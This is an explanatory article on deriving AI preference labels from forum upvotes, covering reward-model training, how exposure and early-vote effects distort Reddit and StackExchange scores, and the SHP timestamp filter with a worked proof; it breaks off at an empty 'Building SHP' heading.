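# Upvote Scores as Preference Labels, and the Effect of Visibility on Them

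## From forum votes to preference labels

Upvote-based preference labels are AI training data that researchers derive from votes on internet forums. Each label records which of two replies to the same question readers preferred. Developers use many of these labels to teach language models, the programs behind chatbots, which answers people like better. Reddit and StackExchange (a network of question-and-answer sites) hold millions of replies that users have already voted up or down. But votes also depend on how many people saw a reply, which the vote count does not show. Much of the work on this kind of data is about when a higher count is evidence of preference.

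### How a model learns from pairs

A preference pair consists of two replies to the same prompt, and the preference label marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, write the label as a variable Y, which equals 0 if the first reply is preferred and 1 if the second is. Labels can come from paid annotators, experts, other AI systems or automatic checkers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against treating them as ground truth, because two reasonable annotators may disagree and an annotator may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

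A reward model takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number, the reward, which should be higher for better replies. Developers usually start from a trained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then train it on preference pairs so that it can score replies in place of human judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model writes replies and is trained to produce ones with high rewards. A simpler use is to generate several replies to a question and keep the one with the highest reward. In both cases, errors in the labels can affect the reward model's scores and, through them, what a chatbot writes.

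The usual link between rewards and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If replies A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Only the difference counts. Adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing, and equal rewards give a probability of one half. Training minimises the loss

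$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

averaged over all pairs. The loss is small when the model already ranks the chosen reply well above the rejected one, and large when it has them the wrong way round.

Suppose the model gives A a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.4. From the difference of 0.8, the formula puts the probability that a person prefers A at about 0.69. The loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, if A is labelled as chosen, and −log 0.31, or 1.17, if B is. The slope of the loss determines how strongly the label moves the rewards. Its size is one minus the probability that the model gave to the labelled outcome, which is 0.31 if the label is A and 0.69 if it is B. If the model ranked this pair correctly, a wrong label therefore moves the rewards more than twice as strongly as a right one would.

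If A is the chosen reply in 70 of 100 near-identical pairs, the average loss is lowest at a reward difference of about 0.85, where the formula gives A a 0.7 probability of being chosen. The model learns to match how often each reply is labeled as chosen, whatever the reason for the labels. Random errors in a minority of labels shrink the gap between A and B but leave A ahead, while errors that mostly favor B can reverse the order.

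Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its behaviour in use, since the raw reward has no absolute meaning. With forum data, the labels on the held-out pairs normally come from votes too, so high accuracy shows that the model agrees with the votes but doesn't establish whether the votes agree with preferences.

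### Turning a thread into a pair

A Reddit thread begins with a post in a topic forum, called a subreddit. Other users reply with comments, and those that reply directly to the post are called top-level comments. To make training data, the developer uses the post as the prompt and the top-level comments as the candidate responses, and derives the label from the votes.

On the Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) dataset page, Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give an example from a cooking subreddit. A user has to take apart about 10 pounds of raspberries, down to the individual seeds, and has been using tweezers. One commenter suggests Pectinex, an enzyme that breaks down cellulose. Another notes that raspberry juice leaves a bright stain that fades within weeks. A program labels the pair by comparing the two comments' scores, so nobody has to annotate it.

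A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. The journal article *What Is Reddit?* gives the example of a post with 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes, which has a score of 8. Reddit also adds one for the author's own vote, and Ethayarajh and colleagues include it in their definition, so the same votes give a score of 9. The extra point never changes which of two comments is ahead, but it does change the ratio between their scores. For example, it turns net votes of 3 and 1 into scores of 4 and 2, which reduces the ratio from 3:1 to 2:1.

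A score of 8 could also come from 108 upvotes and 100 downvotes. Reddit once showed both totals for a post, blurred to deter spam, and then replaced them with the percentage of users who liked it, according to The Daily Dot's *Why Reddit users hate the site’s new voting system*. For comments, SHP records only the net score, so a reply that everybody mildly approved of can have the same score as one that divided its readers.

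According to *What Is Reddit?*, an upvote means that the user likes the content, or at least thinks other people should see it. That is looser than "this reply answers the question better than that one". Voters may not have read both replies, and the site never asked them to compare the two. Somebody makes the comparison afterwards by subtracting one total from the other. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), which uses votes on short stories, calls the result an implicit preference label and distinguishes it from explicit pairwise annotation.

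The simplest method is to take two replies to the same post with different scores and label the higher-scoring one as chosen. Wang and colleagues use nearly this method on StackExchange. They sample two replies at random from those with different net votes, counting the asker's formal acceptance of a reply as one more upvote. Many threads yield no pairs, because most posts in their data have a single reply and many replies have no upvotes, but the sites are large enough that about 15 million pairs remain.

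That scale is the first reason to use forum votes. Even one subreddit can supply a lot of data. r/WritingPrompts, where users write stories in response to prompts, had more than a million stories when Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) drew on it in *LitBench*. The second reason is cost. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts human annotation at 2 to 5 dollars per comparison, a rule of thumb for which it gives no source. At that rate, 15 million comparisons would cost 30 to 75 million dollars. The same guide prices a language model judge at a tenth of the human rate, so forum votes are no longer the only cheap option, though they are still the cheap option that uses human judgment.

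Developers also value the text itself, because people wrote the forum replies for other people who wanted an answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues contrast this "naturally occurring" writing with the machine-written replies in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. However, most reward models end up grading machine-written text, and a model that has only compared human replies may not grade it well.

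### From ELI5 to current datasets

Researchers collected forum answers and their scores before they used the scores as preference labels. Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019), in *ELI5*, built a dataset for training systems to write paragraph-length answers. They took questions posted up to July 2018 on r/explainlikeimfive, a subreddit where users ask for explanations that a five-year-old could follow. They kept the 272,000 questions that had a score of at least two and at least one answer with a score of at least two. The highest-scoring answer in each thread became the reference, the text that a model should learn to produce. A later version on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, whose data card appears in *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021), also covers r/askscience and r/AskHistorians.

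ELI5 contains comments and scores but no preference pairs. It uses scores to select reference answers, which is less demanding than labeling preferences because a reference answer only has to be good. Fan and colleagues checked 500 question–answer pairs and found that 94.5% of the reference answers fully addressed the question. A preference label ranks one answer above another, and it can be wrong even when both answers are good. In 63% of the ELI5 threads, at least one other answer also passed the score threshold. Those threads could supply preference pairs, but the top-scoring answer might not be the one readers would choose if they compared the answers side by side.

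Two years later, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) turned forum scores into comparisons on a large scale. The Anthropic team wanted a reward model, which they call a preference model, that needed little human feedback, because such feedback is expensive. They added a training stage, preference model pretraining, between ordinary language-model training and the final training on human comparisons. In this stage the model learned from millions of pairs from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia's edit history, while the final stage typically used thousands to tens of thousands of pairs.

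For Reddit, they sampled pairs of comment sequences under the same post that were identical except for the last comment. They labeled the sequence whose last comment had more upvotes as "better". They removed deleted comments and comments by bots, and used only a list of subreddits that they believed to have good data, which left 1.1 million training pairs.

StackExchange supplied 5.8 million pairs, scored by a different rule. Each answer's score was the base-2 logarithm of one plus its upvotes, rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the questioner had accepted it. Answers with negative votes got −1. Answers with 12 and 20 upvotes both score 4 and form no pair, while an answer with 40 upvotes scores 5 and beats either. The rounding discards many narrow vote margins. The rule also makes acceptance worth roughly a doubling of the votes, whereas Wang and colleagues count it as a single vote.

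Neither procedure sets a condition on posting time. In their appendix, Askell and colleagues describe how they built the dataset, covering scores, formatting and filtering but not when the comments were posted. Anthropic did not publish the Reddit data, so outsiders cannot check how often the winning comment was the earlier one.

This may not have mattered much for their purpose, because they trained the model on forum pairs first and corrected it with human comparisons later. With only 500 pairs in the final stage, models above roughly a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) performed significantly better if they had first been trained on the forum pairs. However, the ranking transferred poorly. They got better results by splitting each pair into two judgements, that the better text was good and that the worse text was bad. This was about 5 percentage points more accurate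 than ranking with 500 final pairs, and 2 points more accurate with 5,000. They suspected that the model had to unlearn the forum's ordering before it could learn another.

To test the idea, they ranked 676 two-letter symbols at random, pretrained models on increasingly scrambled copies of that ranking, and then trained each model on the original. The more scrambled the copy, the more data the model needed afterwards, and past a certain point pretraining was worse than no pretraining. A toy list of symbols is very different from Reddit, but the experiment gives a reason to care about labels that are consistently wrong, because it shows that a model can need extra data to unlearn a wrong ordering. The harm should be greater when forum pairs are the main training data and no large set of human comparisons follows.

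In 2023, Ethayarajh and colleagues released SHP, a dataset of 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, on subjects ranging from cooking to legal advice. They intended the pairs for training reward models directly, a larger role than forum pairs had played before. In addition to comparing scores, they required that the higher-scoring comment be no older than the other.

Forum labels remain in use. In 2025, Wang and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on their 15 million StackExchange pairs, and they describe no condition on posting time in how they built the pairs. LitBench, which pairs stories from r/WritingPrompts, does take posting time into account. In October 2026, Raychev and colleagues compared their other models with a reference judge trained on 21,000 LitBench pairs. In the same month, *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used LitBench both in its training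 mixture and as one of seven test benchmarks.

Suppose one comment in a thread has a score of 40 and another has a score of 12. The plain recipe labels the first as chosen. That label would be fair if the same readers had seen both comments, but we can't tell from the scores who saw each one.

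## How visibility enters a comment's score

Reddit adds one point for the author's own vote, so the comments that scored 40 and 12 have 39 and 11 net votes from other users. If 1,000 people saw each comment, readers clearly liked the first one better. But if 1,000 people saw the first and only 200 saw the second, the first earned 3.9 net votes per hundred views and the second earned 5.5, so the label marks the wrong comment as preferred.

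### The exposure model

A comment's exposure is the number of potential voters who see it, and its approval rate is the net upvotes it earns per view. If 5% of viewers upvote a comment and 1% downvote it, the approval rate is 4%. For a comment with exposure $N$ and approval rate $a$, the expected score is

$$E[S] = 1 + N \times a$$

where the 1 is the author's own vote. A preference label is meant to compare the approval rates of two comments. The visibility confound is the error of reading a score difference as preference when unequal exposure caused it.

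Suppose 2,000 people see one comment and approve of it at a rate of 3%, while 400 people see another and approve at 8%. The first gets 60 net votes and the second gets 32, so their scores are 61 and 33. The label favors the first comment, although people who saw the second were more than twice as likely to approve of it. When both approval rates are positive, the comment with the lower rate $a_1$ is expected to win if

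$$\frac{N_1}{N_2} > \frac{a_2}{a_1}$$

Here the exposure ratio is 5 and the approval ratio is about 2.7. If only twice as many people had seen the first comment as the second, the label would probably have been right.

More traffic doesn't correct this error, because it is consistent, unlike random noise in the labels. If every view is an independent chance of an upvote and nobody downvotes, luck would put the second comment ahead in fewer than 1 in 500 such threads, and doubling both audiences would make that even rarer.

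Real approval rates are probably far lower than 3% or 8%. Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015), in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, estimate that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view, though they say their data do not give this figure directly. Lower rates leave the inequality unchanged, because only the ratios matter. Forum datasets generally give a comment's score but not its number of views, so in practice the score cannot be divided by views.

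### Time in the thread

Exposure builds up as readers arrive. If $\lambda(t)$ is the rate at which people open the thread at time $t$, and $v(t)$ is the share of them who see a particular comment, then

$$N = \int_{t_{\text{posted}}}^{t_{\text{recorded}}} \lambda(t)\, v(t)\, dt$$

Readers who visit a thread before a comment is posted don't see it. Suppose a thread gets a steady 100 readers an hour, and each sees every comment posted so far. After 20 hours, a comment posted at the start has 2,000 views, while one posted five hours later has 1,500.

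Readers arrive unevenly, however. Glenski and Weninger (2017), in *Predicting User-Interactions on Reddit*, studied a year of clicks and votes from 186 Reddit users who had installed a browser extension. When these users browsed a particular subreddit, most of their interactions with a post came within an hour or two of its submission. If half of a thread's readers come in the first two hours, a comment posted after that misses at least half its possible audience, however long it stays in the thread.

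### Position on the page

Readers start at the top and many stop before the bottom, so even two comments posted a minute apart can have very different exposure. Position bias is the tendency to read and vote on items near the top of a list more than those below.

Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, measured how interaction varied with a post's rank, using the full set of logs from 309 Reddit users between August 2015 and July 2016. A user was about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth. Browsing dropped sharply between ranks 25 and 26, where Reddit's page ended by default. Participants voted on 41,540 posts, 73% of them without first opening either the content or the comments.

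The factor of four probably overstates the effect of position. Reddit puts posts at the top partly because people like them, so the top post might have attracted more clicks anywhere on the page. Glenski and Weninger's analysis of 186 users also found only a small effect of rank on the front page and a clearer one inside subreddits. They suggest that the front page may have better posts at every rank. Both analyses concern lists of posts. Comments usually appear in full, so the 73% figure is weak evidence of how carefully people read them before voting.

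*The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that separates the effect of a post's rank from that of its quality. The researchers showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of r/popular, the site's feed of trending posts. Each screenshot held ten posts, and participants picked one to three that they wanted to read more about. The researchers rotated the posts so that different participants saw the same post at different ranks. Moving a post from the top to ranks 6–10 lowered its odds of selection by about 40%. Only 27 participants said that position had influenced their choices.

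Participants also rated posts for relevance, trustworthiness and quality, and rank had no significant effect on the ratings. This fits the exposure model well, since position changed whether people chose a post without changing what they thought of it. But participants were choosing what to read, not voting. Each screenshot had only ten posts, all already popular, and everyone had to choose at least one. Position may matter more in a thread with hundreds of comments, where readers have to scroll a long way to reach the last one.

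### The early-vote loop

When a site sorts comments by votes, the advantages of being early and being high on the page reinforce each other. An early comment gets votes before other comments arrive, those votes move it up the page, and the higher position brings it more votes.

Suppose two comments have an approval rate of 5%. The first is alone in the thread for 100 readers and gets 5 net votes. Then the second arrives, followed by 1,000 more readers. If all of them see both comments, the totals are 55 and 50, a small advantage for the first. If the first comment stays on top and only half the readers reach the second, the totals are 55 and 25. Even with an approval rate of 8%, the second comment would get only 40. It would never catch up, because every further 1,000 readers would give it 40 votes and the first comment 50.

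Recent evidence indicates that votes affect position. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), an audit of r/popular, found that recent votes and recent comments each made a post more likely to move up. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, describes the same path dependence in comments, which may be prominent partly because earlier users saw and rewarded them.

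### How the "best" order ranks comments

Reddit has tried to weaken this loop. Its older "top" order puts the comments with the highest scores first, which helps early comments because people see them first. In October 2009, Reddit introduced an order called "best", which treats a comment's votes so far as a sample, like an opinion poll, and ranks the comment by the share of upvotes that the sample supports with some confidence. Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) quotes the guest post on Reddit's blog in which the cartoonist Randall Munroe explained the method.

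The formula comes from the Wilson confidence interval, a standard range for an estimated proportion. Miller, in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, recommends sorting by the lower end of this interval and lists Reddit among the sites that took up the method. With $n$ votes, of which a share $p$ are upvotes, the lower end is

$$W = \frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

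with $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. Munroe's examples show what it does. A comment with one upvote and no downvotes has a perfect record but very little evidence behind it, and $W$ is only 0.21. With 10 upvotes and 1 downvote, $W$ is 0.62, which beats the 0.54 of a comment with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes. The "top" order would rank these last two the other way, because their net votes are 9 and 20.

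A good late comment can therefore overtake an early one that drew mixed votes. A comment with five upvotes and no downvotes scores 0.57, enough to pass the comment with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes. In *New “Best” comment sorting system*, the discussion site Less Wrong announced that it was adopting the method, which it expected to significantly improve the visibility of good late comments.

But $W$ depends on the share of voters who upvote, and the formula does not include views. If nobody downvotes, it simplifies to $n/(n + 3.84)$, which rises with every vote, so "best" gives the same order as "top". If the 60 and 32 net votes in the earlier example were all upvotes, the values of $W$ would be 0.94 and 0.89, and the comment with the lower approval rate would stay on top. If its 60 net votes came from 100 upvotes and 40 downvotes instead, its value would be 0.63 and the other comment would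 pass it. The "best" order can correct for exposure when readers downvote comments they dislike, but it does not distinguish readers who saw a comment and did not vote from readers who never saw it.

The 186 logged users cast 27,618 upvotes and 2,431 downvotes on posts, so about 92% of their votes were upvotes. If votes on comments are similar, the "top" and "best" orders should often agree. Ye, Grogan and colleagues (2024), in *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation*, say that the two are often very similar. Critics have complained about Reddit's comment sorting for years. Single Lunch's *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) argues that the earliest comments still tend to stay on top. The developers of Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit, blame Reddit's formula for ignoring time, which leaves newer comments at the bottom, especially in small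 subreddits.

StackExchange answers lacked even this partial protection, at least in 2009, when Stack Overflow described sorting answers by upvotes minus downvotes as its default. In a thread sorted that way, answers with more net votes appear higher. This matters for the millions of StackExchange pairs that Askell et al. and Wang et al. used for training.

### Early comments on mental-health forums

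Ye and colleagues looked for the early advantage in actual comment scores. They collected 96,123 posts from 11 mental-health subreddits, along with about 3.16 million direct replies. They left out posts with fewer than ten direct replies. GPT-4 rated every reply from 1 to 10 on seven criteria, including relevance, empathy and practical suggestions, and they used the average as the reply's quality score.

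Comments posted in the first half hour scored lower on every quality criterion than those posted in the second half hour. Average quality changed little after the first hour. Yet earlier comments tended to receive a larger share of their thread's upvotes.

Some of that advantage would exist even if people voted without reading anything. To estimate how much, the researchers simulated voters who arrive evenly over time and each upvote a random comment among those already posted. Early comments get more votes in this simulation because they are available for longer and compete with fewer comments at first. For example, if ten comments arrive one at a time and the same number of voters follows each arrival, the first comment should get 29% of the votes and the last 1%.

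The real votes favored early comments even more than the simulated votes did. Ye and colleagues think this is probably because voters pay more attention to higher-ranked comments, which tend to be earlier. This is plausible, but the simulation does not separate the effect of a comment's position from the effect of when voters arrive. It assumes that voters arrive at a steady rate. If more of them arrive in the first hours, early comments gain extra votes regardless of their position on the page. The 2015–16 browsing logs suggest that this pattern is common within subreddits.

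The study also found little relationship between votes and quality. The correlation between a comment's place in the vote ranking and its quality score was only −0.08, with the negative sign meaning that higher-ranked comments were slightly better. Exposure could have obscured the effect of quality on votes, but GPT-4's criteria may also differ from what the voters cared about. For example, a joke or a blunt personal story can be popular without offering practical suggestions.

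The top 10% of comments in each thread had lower average quality than the next 10%. But many comments had the same number of upvotes, and Reddit breaks ties in favor of the earlier comment. When the researchers broke ties at random, the top 10% had higher average quality. Two comments with equal scores never form a preference pair, so Reddit's tie-breaking affects what readers see on the page but does not directly produce wrong labels.

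### Experiments with random votes

A comment with many early votes may collect more later because it is good, so researchers have to assign some early votes at random to measure the effect of the votes themselves.

In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a voting experiment on 93,019 Reddit posts between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, a program selected the newest post on the site and, after a random delay of up to an hour, upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. Four days later the program recorded the post's final score, and the researchers removed their own vote from it.

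A single upvote raised the average final score of a post by 11%, and a single downvote lowered it by 5%. Upvoted posts were 24.6% more likely than untouched ones to reach a score of 2,000. The typical post's score hardly changed, since at least half of all posts ended with a score of 2 or less. Most of the effect came from posts that did well, as one would expect if a small early advantage grows through the feedback loop.

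In a parallel experiment, the program voted on the newest comment under a post that was rising in popularity. A downvote lowered the average final score by 37%, while an upvote did not raise it significantly. Tests that compared the whole distribution of scores did find a difference for upvoted comments, but it shrank as the delay before the vote grew and was no longer significant at one hour. An upvote on a comment seems to matter more when it comes early, but the evidence that it starts a large upward feedback loop is weaker than for posts.

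The comment results also need more caution than the post results. The program was supposed to choose each treatment equally often, which would put about 32,000 comments in each group, but 35,704 were upvoted, 31,830 were downvoted and 28,952 were left alone. These differences are too large to be chance. The paper's introduction puts the total at 128,316 comments, while its table has 96,486. If comments dropped out for reasons connected with the votes they received, the comparison could be biased. The program also took the newest comment of any kind, so some would have been replies to other comments, which do not compete with the top-level comments used for preference pairs.

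In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor reported a similar experiment on an unnamed news site. According to MIT News, they changed the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. Compared with untouched comments, those given an extra upvote were 32% more likely to be upvoted by the next person who saw them, and their final ratings were 25% higher on average. Comments given an extra downvote attracted more downvotes, but also enough upvotes from people correcting the rating to cancel the effect.

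Positive votes attracted more positive votes on some topics (politics, business, and culture and society) but not on others (economics, IT, fun and general news). If Reddit communities differ in a similar way, the same early lead could distort the labels from one subreddit and barely affect those from another.

### Higher position or herding

An upvote can attract further votes in two ways. It can move the comment up the page, where more people see it, or it can raise the displayed score and sway people who would have seen the comment anyway, which is called herding. In the exposure model, a higher position raises $N$, while herding changes $a$.

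On Reddit, one added vote can affect later votes through both visibility and herding. Glenski and Weninger are confident that visibility explains most of the rise in post scores, since most votes on Reddit are upvotes and more viewers should mean a higher score. This is reasonable, but their experiment cannot separate visibility from herding, and they did not record the position of comments. They suspect that a downvote was so damaging to comments because Reddit showed only the top 200 by default, and in a large thread one downvote could push a comment out of view.

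The news site gives a cleaner test of herding. As Glenski and Weninger point out, it sorted comments by recency, so an added vote could not move a comment up the page. The 25% rise must have come from people's reactions to the rating itself. A higher rating might change people's opinion of a comment or simply prompt more of them to vote. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a summary by one of the experimenters (Taylor, 2013), reports that the added votes did draw attention and extra voting. The added votes also changed the proportion of upvotes among similar users, and the researchers concluded that changed opinions were at least part of the effect.

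These experiments are more than a decade old. Reddit has since changed how it displays votes and introduced r/popular as a default front page, so the effects may now be larger or smaller. In 2025, Chan and colleagues varied position and displayed scores separately by hiding the vote and comment counts from some participants. Position affected which posts people chose, while the counts had no detectable effect. The news-site result may still hold for voting, because a number that does not affect what people read could affect how they vote afterwards. All ten posts on a trending feed also have high scores, so the scores do little to distinguish them.

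Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, estimated both effects from the order in which votes arrived in 120 StackExchange communities. Their model gives the probability that a vote is positive as

$$P(\text{upvote}) = \sigma\left(q + \lambda R + \nu L + \frac{\beta}{1 + D}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model, $q$ is the answer's quality, $R$ is the share of earlier votes that were positive, $L$ is the answer's relative length and $D$ is its rank on the page. A large $\lambda$ suggests herding, and a large $\beta$ suggests an effect of position. Mathematics communities showed strong herding and a weaker effect of position, while politics and philosophy communities showed the reverse.

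The model makes the strong assumption that relative length is the only thing that influences both an answer's vote history and the next vote. It also uses only votes that people cast, since the data do not show who read an answer and didn't vote. The position effect it estimates is therefore a change in how likely a cast vote is to be positive. The model does not measure how many people see each answer, which is the larger worry for preference labels.

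*Good Question! (2026)* gave random upvotes to questions on Stack Overflow. An upvote there both encourages the asker and changes what other users see, and the researchers say their design cannot separate the two effects. The Reddit experiments have the same problem. No recent experiment seems to have randomly changed the position of Reddit comments and counted the votes that followed.

If Reddit published view counts, a developer could divide net votes by views to remove the effect of position on exposure. This would not remove the effect of herding, which changes the approval rate itself. Suppose that, without seeing scores, 5% of readers would approve of one comment and 5.5% would approve of another. If an early lead raised the first comment's rate by a quarter, to 6.25%, the label would wrongly favor that comment even if the same people saw both.

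## The timestamp rule, step by step

Forum datasets rarely include view counts, but they usually include the time of each comment, down to the second. The timestamp rule uses these times as a partial substitute for view counts. A developer who follows it keeps a pair of comments only if the higher-scoring one was posted later.

### The inference

When the earlier of two comments has the higher score, either preference or exposure could explain its lead. When the later comment has the higher score, preference is the better explanation, because the later comment missed every reader who left before it appeared, which should have held its score down. Ethayarajh and colleagues, who built SHP on this reasoning, cautiously call the later comment "ostensibly" more preferred.

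When the earlier comment has the higher score, the developer leaves the pair out because the evidence is ambiguous. The rule never reverses a label to mark the later comment as preferred.

### Proof in the exposure model

The exposure model turns this argument into a short proof. Call the earlier comment 1 and the later comment 2. Their views are $N_1$ and $N_2$, their approval rates are $a_1$ and $a_2$, and their scores are $S_1$ and $S_2$. For the moment, treat each score as exactly what the model expects:

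$$S_1 = 1 + N_1 a_1, \qquad S_2 = 1 + N_2 a_2$$

Suppose that the later comment had no more views than the earlier one ($N_2 \le N_1$), that the earlier one has a positive approval rate ($a_1 > 0$), and that the later one has the higher score ($S_2 > S_1$). Then

$$N_2 a_2 > N_1 a_1 \ge N_2 a_1$$

The first inequality compares the scores without the authors' own votes. The second holds because the earlier comment had at least as many views, and extra views add votes when the approval rate is positive. $N_2$ can't be zero, because a comment nobody saw would have no net votes and couldn't be ahead. Dividing by $N_2$ gives $a_2 > a_1$, so the later comment has the higher approval rate.

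The scores also set a minimum for the difference between the two rates:

$$\frac{a_2}{a_1} = \frac{S_2 - 1}{S_1 - 1} \times \frac{N_1}{N_2} \ge \frac{S_2 - 1}{S_1 - 1}$$

If the later comment scored 80 and the earlier one 45, the later comment's approval rate is at least 79/44, or 1.8, times the earlier one's. If the earlier comment had twice as many views, the ratio is 3.6.

When the earlier comment has the higher score, the same steps give only $a_1 > (N_2/N_1)\, a_2$. The earlier comment can satisfy this with a lower approval rate if enough extra people saw it, so the scores don't establish which comment has the higher approval rate.

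### What the proof assumes

The assumption that carries most of the weight is that the later comment had no more views. A timestamp makes this likely but doesn't guarantee it. With the notation from the exposure model, where $\lambda(t)$ is the rate at which readers open the thread and $v_1(t)$ and $v_2(t)$ are the shares of them who see each comment, the difference in views at the time $T$ when someone records the scores is

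$$N_1 - N_2 = \int_{t_1}^{t_2} \lambda v_1\, dt + \int_{t_2}^{T} \lambda\,(v_1 - v_2)\, dt$$

The first integral is the earlier comment's head start, which can't be negative. The second covers the period when both comments are in the thread, and it is negative if the later comment has a better place on the page. The assumption holds as long as the head start is at least as large as any such loss. Both comments must come from the same thread so that they share $\lambda(t)$ and neither gains an advantage from being in a busier subreddit.

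The earlier comment's approval rate also has to be positive, because extra views lower the score of a comment that readers dislike. Suppose 1,000 people see an earlier comment with an approval rate of −1%, and 100 people see a later one with a rate of −5%. Their expected scores are −9 and −4, so the later comment has the higher score despite its lower approval rate.

The model also gives each comment a single approval rate, which doesn't depend on who is reading or on the score already displayed. The proof concerns only these rates, so it doesn't rule out errors in the labels if herding has changed them.

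Finally, the proof treats the votes people actually cast as the expected votes. In one SHP pair, from an r/AskAcademia thread, a comment that scored 54 beat one that was 12 minutes older and scored 52. A few voters could easily have reversed that order.

Once luck plays a part, the rule can only make a correct label more likely. To see by how much, take 200 pairs with made-up rates. In half of them the later comment is better, and it overcomes its lack of exposure half the time. In the other half the earlier comment is better, and the later one gets ahead by luck 5% of the time. The outcomes are then:

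| | Later comment is better | Earlier comment is better | Share of labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later comment scores higher | 50 | 5 | 91% |
| Earlier comment scores higher | 50 | 95 | 66% |

The plain recipe labels all 200 pairs and gets 145 right, or about 73%. The timestamp rule keeps 55 and gets 50 right. It removes 50 wrong labels but also 95 correct ones, because an early lead is still evidence of preference, though weak.

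### A thread of four comments

Suppose a thread has four comments, with scores of 120, 45, 80 and 6 in order of posting. They form six pairs. The comment with 120 came first and scored highest, so the rule drops all three of its pairs. The comment with 6 came last and scored lowest, so the rule also drops its other two pairs. The rule keeps only the remaining pair, in which the later comment scored higher, 80 to 45.

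The plain recipe would have used all six labels. Whether the other five are right depends on view counts that the developer can't see. The table gives the approval rates in two cases. In the first, 4,000 people see each comment. In the second, 4,000 see the first comment, 1,000 see each of the next two, and 50 see the last.

| Order of posting | Score | Net votes from others | Approval rate with equal views | Approval rate with falling views |
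|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 119 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 45 | 44 | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 80 | 79 | 2.0% | 7.9% |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 0.1% | 10.0% |

With equal views, all six plain labels are right. With falling views, the order of approval is 4, 3, 2, 1, and the five labels that the rule drops are all wrong. The label it keeps is right in both cases, and the proof shows that it is right whenever the third comment had no more views than the second.

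The comment with a score of 120 never enters the data, even though it may be the best answer in the thread. A comment can be chosen in a pair only if an older comment has a lower score, and rejected only if a newer comment has a higher score. A comment that is both first and highest-scoring meets neither condition. The last comment in this thread is also missing, because it has the lowest score and no comment is newer. If scores fall in order of posting, the whole thread yields no pairs.

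A real thread shows a similar pattern. In 2020, someone on r/AskAcademia asked professors not to praise students whose presentations run over time. SHP includes 20 comments from that thread, with scores from 2 to 17. Of the 190 possible pairs, 28 are ties, the earlier comment has the higher score in 105, and the later one does in 57. The rule therefore keeps about 35% of the untied pairs, whereas it would keep about half if posting order had nothing to do with scores. The share for the full thread could be lower, since comments that formed no surviving pair are missing from the count.

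The highest-scoring of the twenty comments, with 17, came from someone who cuts off students when their time runs out. It was the second oldest, so it is the chosen comment in only one pair, against the one comment posted before it. Three much later comments with scores of 4 are each the chosen comment in eight pairs. Under the rule, late comments with modest scores can therefore serve as examples of good answers in the training data more often than an early comment with a high score.

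### How the SHP team arrived at the rule

The rule has a simple rationale, but the SHP team seems to have found the rule by checking which labels a model could learn. In the forum thread *Any Discussion in the original paper*, a member of the team explains that they began with unfiltered pairs and measured their usable information. This measure, from a 2022 paper by Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, is how much better a given family of models can predict the label with the input than without it.

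For a single pair, the gain is

$$\text{PVI} = \log_2 p(\text{label} \mid \text{pair}) - \log_2 p(\text{label} \mid \text{no input})$$

where PVI stands for pointwise V-information, and V is the family of models. When the two labels are equally common, a model that reads nothing gives each a probability of one half, so the second term is −1. If a model that reads the comments gives the recorded label a probability of 0.9, the PVI is about 0.85 bits. A probability of 0.5 gives zero, and a lower one gives a negative value. The average over all pairs is the usable information of the dataset.

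For the unfiltered pairs the average was zero, so reading the comments did not help the models predict the labels. When the team plotted the PVI of individual pairs, the easiest ones to learn all had the higher-scoring comment written after the lower-scoring one. The team concluded that posting time was a confound and filtered the pairs accordingly. According to the same reply, the filtered dataset had about as much usable information for T5-xl, a language model from Google, as the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

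This is useful evidence that the filter removes something harmful, because noisy labels should be hard to predict from the text. But the account is a short forum reply, without the plots or the figures for each group. The result of zero is also surprising, because Askell and colleagues trained on forum pairs with no condition on posting time and found that this helped later training, so such pairs can't all be useless. The teams used different models, and Askell and colleagues mixed Reddit with StackExchange and Wikipedia, which may explain the difference. A label can also be easy to learn without being right, for example if it follows a superficial feature of the text.

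### Building SHP

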